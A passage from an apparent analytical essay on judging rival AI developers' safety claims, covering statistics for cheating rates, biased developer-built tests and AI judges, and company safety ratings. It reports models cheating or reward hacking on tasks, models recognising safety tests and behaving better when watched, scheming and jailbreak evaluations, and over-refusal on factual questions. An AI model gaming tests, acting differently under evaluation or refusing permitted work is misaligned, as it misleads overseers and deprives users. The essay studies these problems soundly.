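Running the same test again would give slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect, because intervals calculated in this way contain the true value in about 95% of cases. For a failure rate p measured over n independent runs, the interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

AISI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are p = 12.6% and n = 475, which give a margin of 3.0 percentage points. The next table gives these figures for all five models. Its last column shows the ranks each model could hold, where 1 is the least cheating, based on comparing it with each of the others at the usual 5% significance level.

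| Model | Cheating rate | 95% interval | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.2% | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.7% | 1 to 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.3% | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% | 3 to 5 |

GPT-5.5 came third, but it could actually be the best or the worst of the five. Mythos Preview came first but could actually be third. A press release that says "ranked first" omits this uncertainty.

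It is tempting to compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this is too strict. The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap slightly, between 9.6% and 10.2%. It would take bad luck in one direction for Mythos Preview and in the other for Sol to bring the true rates together, and both happening at once is less likely than either alone. The better method is to calculate an interval for the difference:

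(pA − pB) ± 1.96 × √(pA × (1 − pA) / nA + pB × (1 − pB) / nB)

The difference is 4.8 points and the margin of error is 3.8, so the interval runs from 1.0 to 8.6. It excludes zero, so Mythos Preview probably cheated less.

Another common shortcut, checking whether one model's score lies outside the other's interval, is too lenient. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, and the 8.0% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Neon lies just outside it. But Neon's score is uncertain too. If its margin is about as wide as Opus 5.5's, the interval for the difference runs from roughly −1 to 9 points, so Opus 5.5 may not be ahead at all. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7, which scored 50.9%, is far too large to be luck.

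#### Many comparisons at once

The 5% level means that if two models are equally safe, a test will wrongly find a difference between them one time in 20. This adds up when there are many models. Nine developers make 36 pairs:

9 × 8 / 2 = 36

If all nine models were equally safe, comparing all 36 pairs at the 5% significance level would still produce about two false differences on average (36 × 0.05 = 1.8). If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%. A developer could use a single false difference in its favor to claim that its model is safer than a rival's.

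Chance will also make the top and bottom of a ranking look far apart. Suppose nine developers' models all have a true failure rate of 10%, and a tester runs each of them 475 times. The best and worst scores will typically differ by about 4 percentage points.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 36 pairs, a difference counts only if chance would produce one that large less than about 0.14% of the time. The five models AISI tested make ten pairs, so the threshold is 0.5%. Three of the ten differences pass the ordinary 5% test, and all three favour Claude. Only the largest, between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, passes the corrected test. The correction is cautious, so it will sometimes miss a real difference.

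A more powerful approach is to make a single comparison that answers the question. To find out whether Anthropic's models cheat less than OpenAI's, an observer could average the cheating rates of each developer's models instead of comparing the models one by one. The averages are 8.5% for Anthropic and 12.7% for OpenAI, and the interval for the difference is 1.8 to 6.7 points. This is clearer evidence than most of the separate pairs give that the Anthropic models AISI tested cheated less on these tasks. But the observer has to choose the comparison before seeing the scores, because anyone can find a favorable one afterwards.

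#### Counting the right thing

The formulas assume that every run is independent, but repeated runs on the same task are not. The real intervals are therefore often wider, and the difference can be large enough to change the conclusion.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models with a tool made by Aymara AI, where Contreras works. Each model answered 25 prompts on each of ten subjects, such as misinformation and self-harm. Average safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. An analysis of variance, which checks whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a significant difference among the models but doesn't show which ones differ from each other. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally safe, about nine or ten pairs would still look different by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

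Scores differed even more between subjects than between models. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Each model has 250 answers but only ten subject scores, so an observer has to decide whether to use 250 or ten as the sample size.

Suppose one model in a study of this design scores 78% and another 70%. If the 250 answers are treated as independent, the interval for the 8-point lead is 0.3 to 15.7, so the lead looks real. But if the lead varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the ten subjects are treated as the sample, the interval is about −3 to 19, and the lead could be zero. The first calculation tests whether the model is safer on these ten subjects, while the second tests whether it would probably be safer on other subjects too, which is closer to what a developer means when it calls its model the safest.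 The same distinction applies to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. Repeating each one five times makes the score on those scenarios more precise, but only new scenarios would show whether the lead extends beyond them.

#### How large a test has to be

Leading models now rarely fail some tests, so telling them apart takes many runs. If one model fails 2% of the time and another 4%, a tester needs about 1,100 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 100 runs of each, the tester would usually miss it.

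A score of zero also needs an interval, because a model that never fails in n runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n. GPT-5.4 and Claude both scored zero in Meta's test of harmful actions by agents, but they may not be equally safe. If each score came from 100 runs, either model could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

An interval for the actual gap also gives an interval for overplacement. Suppose Anthropic had believed that Mythos Preview's cheating rate was 10 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's results put the real difference between 1.0 and 8.6 points, so Anthropic would have overplaced itself by between 1.4 and 9.0 points. An observer could say that Anthropic was ahead and had overestimated its lead, but not whether it was wrong slightly or by nearly the whole 10 points. If Anthropic had believed in a lead of 5 points, the same results could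 not show whether it overplaced or underplaced itself. Picking the leader after seeing the scores also tends to overstate its lead, so the best estimate of the lead will usually be somewhat smaller than the measured one.

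## Checking whether the test favours one developer

Running a test more times measures the gap between developers more precisely, but it doesn't correct a test that favours one developer's models. If two developers are equally safe and the test adds 5 points to one developer's score, a million runs will show a 5-point lead with almost no margin of error. The bias can come from who wrote the questions, who graded the answers, whether the models recognised the test, how capable the models are, or how refusals are scored.

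### Tests that developers build themselves

A developer that writes its own safety tests can run them throughout training and fix the failures they reveal. Its models will then do well on those tests, even if they would still fail on similar problems that the tests leave out. A rival has not tuned its models to those tests. OpenAI's claim that Astra causes fewer misaligned outcomes than other models rests on a test of this kind.

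A test built by a developer also reflects that developer's rules. If one company wants its models to discuss a subject and another wants them to decline, the same answer will pass one company's test and fail the other's. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their collaborators generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. In many of them, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently.

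The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its internal tests on the other's public models, after both had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. For Anthropic's tests, the table draws on *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report.

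| Whose test | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| OpenAI's | Obeying the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Claude slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the others |
| OpenAI's | Resisting jailbreaks, with 60 questions in about 20 variations each | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude, though largely because of grading errors |
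| OpenAI's | Answering factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| OpenAI's | Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
| Anthropic's | Misaligned behaviour in simulated settings | o3 better than Opus 4 on most measures; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini worse than comparable Claude models, especially on helping with misuse |

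GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a seriously misaligned model.

Each company's tests produced some wins for the other, which we would not expect if the tests simply favoured the company that built them. The way OpenAI built its tests explains part of this. For the test of conflicting instructions, human testers had looked for conversations that broke particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude, which may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good result was unsurprising for this reason. It had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models.

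Whether a test helps or hurts the developer that built it depends partly on timing. Prompts that a developer collects by breaking its current model make that model look bad, but they make the next model look good once the developer has trained it to resist them.

Small set-up choices matter too. In one test, the models had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models can take instructions in a separate "developer message", which Claude doesn't have, so OpenAI left it out to make the comparison more direct. With the message included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Comparing each company's best set-up would have given a more favourable result for OpenAI.

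OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's and did not have the same access to both. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not show how often the models misbehaved in ordinary use. Both companies have since replaced the models, so the exercise is better evidence about tests than about which company's models are safer now.

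An exchange of this kind lets an observer estimate the home advantage. If developers A and B each test both companies' models, then:

home advantage = (A's lead on A's tests − A's lead on B's tests) / 2

Suppose A leads B by 10 points on A's tests and trails by 2 on B's. The home advantage is 6 points, and the best estimate of A's real lead is the average of the two results, or 4. This assumes that both companies have the same home advantage and that their tests cover similar risks on similar scales. If the companies don't exchange tests, an outsider can write new questions on the same subject. If a 10-point lead shrinks to 3 on the new questions, most of the original lead was specific to the original test.

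OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine some of its tests. In November 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at the company from early December. They would review selected internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and would see the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace, and controls what its report concludes. But OpenAI decides on requests for more access, can ask for redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The review could show whether OpenAI's tests measure what they should, but it won't show how rivals' models would do on them unless Transluce tests those models too.

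### AI judges and their own families

Testers with thousands of answers to grade often use an AI model as the judge. The judge may favour answers from models made by its own developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too highly. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from their own developers. However, Meta's Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

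Hiding the models' names does little to stop a model from favouring its own answers when it acts as a judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. The judges probably favoured the kind of answer they would have given themselves, whether or not the names were shown.

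A high mark for one's own answer can also be correct. If a judge gives its own model 90 and a rival 80, the model may simply have answered better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's mark with an independent one for the same answer:

bias = judge's score for its own answer − independent score for that answer

If independent graders also give the model 90, the judge shows no bias, and if they give it 84, the bias is 6 points. This correction can still mislead, because *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that a judge's uncertainty about which answer is better can produce results that look like self-preference. It recommends checking how the judge handles comparable answers that are not its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) extends the problem to panels in which no model grades itself but some grade related models, and proposes a correction that does not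 need an independent score for every answer.

These biases may be smaller when a judge decides whether an answer is safe rather than which answer is better. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, regraded its results with each of its three judges separately and found no strong tendency for judges to grade their own model families more leniently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the only judge, gave the least stable results and agreed least with human graders. I would not rely on clear grading rules to remove the problem, though, because *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted under fully objective rules.

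A judge with no preference for any developer's answers can still favour one developer by misgrading its rivals more often. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes about every model's responses to jailbreaks, but more often about Claude's. It graded blunt refusals accurately but often misgraded polite redirection. One jailbreak asked how a landlord could turn away families and disabled people without saying so. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully and fairly, and the grader marked this as a failure. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers concluded that such errors caused most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

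An outsider who can see the answers can make the same check. Suppose a judge marks 10% of A's answers and 5% of B's as harmful. People read the marked answers and find that 60% of A's and 20% of B's were harmless. The corrected rates are 4% for both, and B's lead disappears. They should also read a sample of the answers the judge passed, because it may have missed harmful ones.

A quicker check is to regrade everything with a judge from a third developer. Averaging the results of A's and B's judges is less reliable, because the two biases cancel only if they are equal. If A's judge adds 4 points to A's score and B's judge adds 1 to B's, the average overstates A's lead by 1.5 points.

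### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses models' ability to recognise tests as a limit of fixed tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Partly for this reason, OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

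If one developer's models recognise tests more often than another's, the ranking can even reverse. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises, a its failure rate when it recognises the test, and u its failure rate when it doesn't. Then:

measured failure rate = r × a + (1 − r) × u

| Model | Failure rate when unaware (u) | Failure rate when aware (a) | Share of tests recognised (r) | Measured failure rate |
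|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 80% | 8.0% |
| B | 12% | 5% | 10% | 11.3% |

A appears to be 3.3 points safer than B. In real use, where neither model suspects a test, A is 8 points less safe.

Recent experiments suggest real differences could be this large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes running two of Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A rival that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would look 14 points safer than Fable 5.2 without the line and 13 points less safe with it.

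On peralice's wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap. peralice tentatively thinks the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 differs mainly in avoiding recognisable traps. The work took only a couple of days, and the 34% and 7% figures come from a single, very obvious trap, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

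#### Comparing recognition across developers

No one has measured how often models recognise tests in the same way for all the leading developers, but the available figures suggest that the rate varies. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark stated that it was in a test more often than any other model Apollo had seen, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. In its reasoning, Muse Spark named Apollo and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

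Anthropic instead looks inside the model for signs that it recognised a test and that this shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's figures include recognition that the model never mentions, while Apollo's include only what a model states, so an observer can't compare the two. A model that says it suspects a test may also be no more suspicious than one that doesn't say so.

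Differences between developers can also disappear quickly. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research and says it covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A correction for such differences could be badly out of date if it is based on last year's models.

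A single recognition score for each developer would not be enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and concluded that benchmarks of test recognition measure different things that are only partly related. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is similar, that the 43% figure shows how often recognition affected a choice, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

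Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gaps were largest for models that most often misjudged what the test was for.

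Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the test's aim correctly improved the results substantially, and naming the wrong aim made them worse. A model that misidentifies the aim as measuring persistence, for example, might continue despite a warning that the testers wanted it to respect. The line that peralice added to the prompt also hinted at the aim, which may partly explain why it changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much.

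An outsider can run the test on each developer's models with and without a line stating its real purpose, and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the original ranking is poor evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. An unchanged ranking is less conclusive, because a model may recognise the test in both conditions. Real conversations are harder to mistake for tests, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores using public ones so that people without access to a company's private records can make such checks. Public conversations may still differ from a particular buyer's intended use.

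### Safety scores that measure ability

Some safety tests reward models for being generally capable. A model that knows more will repeat fewer false beliefs, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on standard ability tests into one score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. The two were closely related for many benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The researchers warned that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe, because they also know more about weapons.

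The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic a year later had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks much better than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But reasoning models from each company had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming. Extra ability therefore seems to help much more with some kinds of safety than with others.

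A model can also look safe because it lacks ability. OpenAI noticed that Claude sometimes resisted jailbreaks translated into less common languages, such as Guarani, apparently because it had not understood the request. A later model that understood Guarani better could fail the same test even if its safeguards were just as strong.

More capable models may also have an advantage because they are better at recognising tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) observe in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. A new model might therefore score better than its predecessor because it is safer, because it has more knowledge, or because it recognises the test.

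To check for this, an observer can plot many models' safety scores against their scores on an independent ability test. Suppose models that score 10 points higher on ability typically score 6 points higher on safety.

| | Ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 70 | 88 |
| Developer B | 60 | 84 |

A leads B by 4 points on safety, slightly less than the 6 points we would expect from its greater ability. A could therefore lose its lead when B releases a more capable model.

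A buyer who wants fewer false answers still benefits from the 4 points, whatever their cause. The adjustment matters more for a claim that a developer takes more care than its rivals, or that its safety methods work better. The adjustment also requires results from many models. With only four or five developers, an observer can't tell whether the most capable models are safer because of their ability or because their developers also spend more on safety.

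### When refusing counts as safe

Claude often refused to answer in OpenAI's factual tests, which made it look safer when only wrong answers were counted. On one set of short questions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than o3 but also fewer right ones, and the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for all three. OpenAI counted a refusal as better than a wrong answer, but it isn't obvious how much better.

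Suppose two models each face 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| Willing | 45 | 45 | 10 |

Both are right half the time when they answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 point and a refusal cost k points, so that a lower total is better:

cost = wrong answers + k × refusals

| Cost of a refusal (k) | Cautious model | Willing model | Better model |
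|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 45 | Cautious |
| 0.25 | 32.5 | 47.5 | Cautious |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 67.5 | 52.5 | Willing |
| 1 | 85 | 55 | Willing |

The ranking flips when a refusal costs half as much as a wrong answer. An observer can calculate this break-even point for any pair of models in which one makes fewer mistakes and refuses more:

break-even k = difference in wrong answers / difference in refusals

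The break-even point here is 30 / 60, or 0.5. If a developer uses a combined score to claim it is safer, the observer should ask how much weight the score gives to refusals and whether that weight is close to the break-even point.

Refusals can also hide how a model behaves once it agrees to a task. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to explain how they checked for this. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 agent tasks and breaks the rules in 5 of the other 20, while a rival refuses 10 and breaks the rules in 9 of the other 90. Across all 100 tasks, the first model looks safer, with a failure rate of 5% against 9%. But among the tasks each model attempted, the rates are 25% and 10%. Some of this difference may arise because the models attempted different tasks, so the fairest comparison uses only tasks that both attempted.

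## Measuring the gap between practices from public disclosures

Some comparative safety claims are about how a company works rather than how its models behave. One example is Suleyman's suggestion that few rivals shared Microsoft's position on human control. No common test can check such claims, because an outsider can send the same prompts to two models but can't put two companies in the same situation and watch what their staff do. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies publish.

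A company can promise more than it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI committed in its safety framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI, the non-profit that carried out the study, adds that xAI's draft framework had included specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and the final framework, released in August 2025, no longer contained them.

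A company can also do more than it publishes. Describing how it protects its models' weights could help thieves, for example, so a careful company might say little about it.

Outsiders occasionally get to examine a company's systems directly. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Anthropic's published policies would not have revealed them. But the result can't show whether Anthropic's systems are better or worse than a rival's unless the rival undergoes the same exercise.

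### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The broadest comparison of practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, the Institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains, including whether a company pays outsiders who find safety flaws and whether its employees can safely report concerns. The Institute also sent 35 questions to each of the nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

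The index's seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
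|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
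| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic leads in every area except risk assessment, where the Institute ranks OpenAI first for its broader range of tests and its work with outside testers. The letter grades don't show this because all three leaders got a C+ in that area. Anthropic's overall lead is therefore weak evidence that it tests models more carefully than its rivals.

Anthropic's first place doesn't depend much on how the Institute weighted the domains. Its letter grade is at least as high as every rival's in all six domains, so only a very heavy weight on risk assessment could put OpenAI ahead. The weights matter more lower down, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 and both beat Meta on current harms.

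The index measures more than practices. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are benchmark scores for the companies' models. Ten of the 37 indicators overall are about sharing information, including whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. If an observer interested only in conduct left out the information-sharing domain, the top three companies would stay in the same order.

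The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so poor transparency is difficult to tell apart from poor practice. For example, xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh the first time since the original edition that it didn't answer the survey. Some of the drop probably reflects conduct, since reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors. But the reviewers also had less information, and the score doesn't separate the effect of missing information from that of conduct.

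The Institute also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made reassuring statements about safety that their conduct did not match. Reviewers contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's largely uncooperative stance on policy. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month. The Institute concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". However, much of this evidence is about lobbying, and a company could oppose a safety law it considers badly written while taking great care over its own models.

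One reviewer complained that companies were "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks. That is close to an accusation of overplacement, but it could equally describe advertising the companies don't believe.

### What the averages hide

The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. This may help reviewers grade frankly, but it prevents outsiders from seeing whether they agreed. If four reviewers all give a company a C, its average is 2.0. If two give it an A and two give it an F, its average is also 2.0, but a buyer would want to know why the reviewers were so divided.

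Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of whistleblower retaliation, but all three still got an F.

Without the individual grades, it is also impossible to say how secure Anthropic's lead of 0.38 points over OpenAI is. Suppose all seven reviewers had graded both companies in every domain, and let s be the standard deviation of the seven leads they gave Anthropic. With so few reviewers, the 95% margin of error is

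2.45 × s / √7

The lead exceeds this margin only if s is below about 0.41, slightly more than the 0.3 points between a C and a C+. If the reviewers differed by more than 0.41, another panel of similar experts could plausibly have put OpenAI first. The true margin is harder to calculate because not every reviewer graded every domain.

Having different reviewers grade different domains affects comparisons between domains more than comparisons between companies. A strict reviewer who grades only existential safety will lower every company's grade in that domain but leave the companies' order much the same. But the gap between Anthropic's D+ for existential safety and its B for governance may partly reflect differences in reviewers' standards.

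Changes over time are uncertain for similar reasons. The Institute's table shows OpenAI falling from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the panel had gained a member and the index had gained two indicators. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is also just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the Institute still gives the grade as C+ in its text. The Institute could settle some of these questions by publishing the spread of grades in each domain, without saying which panel member gave which grade.

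### Whether other ratings agree

SaferAI's December 2025 rating is narrower, covering only the text of twelve companies' safety frameworks. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

SaferAI ranked Anthropic first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI rated an older version of Anthropic's policy. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. There is reason to treat G42's position with caution, because SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the company's framework.

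Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI depends on how the areas are weighted. OpenAI scored higher on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analysing them (28% to 21%), while Anthropic scored higher on reducing them (41% to 38%) and on governance (49% to 35%). If governance counted half as much as each of the other areas, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%.

A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), broke eight commitments that companies made in 2023 and 2024 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators.

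| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, December 2025 | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three studies, though their order is reversed in the White House study. In SaferAI's study, Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind. SaferAI explains that Meta describes concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind leaves itself more discretion.

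The swaps all involve small gaps. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on the White House commitments comes from one indicator out of 30. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480, or about seven per company, before the whole team settled on final scores. A one-indicator gap is therefore too small to rank one company above another.

The similarity of the rankings is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks. With only four companies, two random orders would match exactly or differ only by swapping two neighbours one time in six. The ratings also share evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, which makes up a sixth of its overall score, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence SaferAI had collected, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading. More importantly, all three ratings rely heavily on what the companies publish,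 so a company that publishes a lot could do well in all of them without being safer.

SaferAI's earlier ratings also counted research papers and system cards, which could favour larger companies because they publish more. Partly for this reason, SaferAI narrowed its study to companies' frameworks, but the narrower method misses good practices that a company describes outside its framework.

In the fourth study, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little supervision. For 25 of the 30, they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about outside testing. Each agent had eight entries on safety, and 135 of the 240 were empty. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight. The study doesn't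 rank agents by safety, but it found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported most thoroughly. These are also the top four companies in the White House study.

### Putting bounds on what is missing

Staufer and colleagues recorded "None" when they had confirmed that an agent lacked something and "None found" when they had found no public information about it. The White House study gave a company 0 in both cases. An observer who records the two separately can work out how much the missing information matters.

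Suppose a good developer would follow ten practices. Developer A discloses what it does about eight of them, and six of the eight are good. The other two could both be bad or both be good, so A follows between 6 and 8 good practices. Developer B discloses only four, all of them good, so it follows between 4 and 10. In general:

lowest possible total = good practices disclosed

highest possible total = good practices disclosed + practices not disclosed

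The ranges overlap, so the disclosures don't show who is ahead. A's lead could be anything from −4 (6 against 10) to 4 (8 against 4). If A claimed and believed that it followed three more good practices than B, its overplacement would be between −1 and 7, and the verdict would be "undetermined".

Ratings usually avoid this answer by making an assumption about the practices that companies don't disclose. The choice of assumption can decide who wins.

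| Assumption about undisclosed practices | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None are good | 6 | 4 | A |
| Half are good | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| They are as good as the same developer's disclosed ones | 7.5 | 10 | B |

A rating that counts only documented practices relies on the first assumption. Someone who concludes that B is safer because all of B's disclosed practices are good, compared with three quarters of A's, relies on the third.

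A company that doesn't mention a good practice probably doesn't follow it, because good practices are worth advertising. However, companies may also stay silent to protect security measures or trade secrets, or because a detailed public commitment can create legal liability. Expectations also differ between countries. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they respond to government standards instead, and it gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this.

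An observer may only need to ask how strong an assumption the conclusion requires. In the example, A is certainly ahead only if fewer than two of B's six undisclosed practices are good. An observer who finds that plausible can rank A first and state the assumption, so that readers who doubt it can reject the ranking.

The same method gives very wide ranges for the White House study. The researchers found evidence that OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, so the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 30. Anthropic's range is 24 to 30 and Google's is 23 to 30. Apple came last with 4, but its range of 4 to 30 overlaps with all the others. Apple is unlikely to have secretly kept all its promises, so an observer would narrow its range. The order of the top three, though, depends entirely on what the researchers could find.

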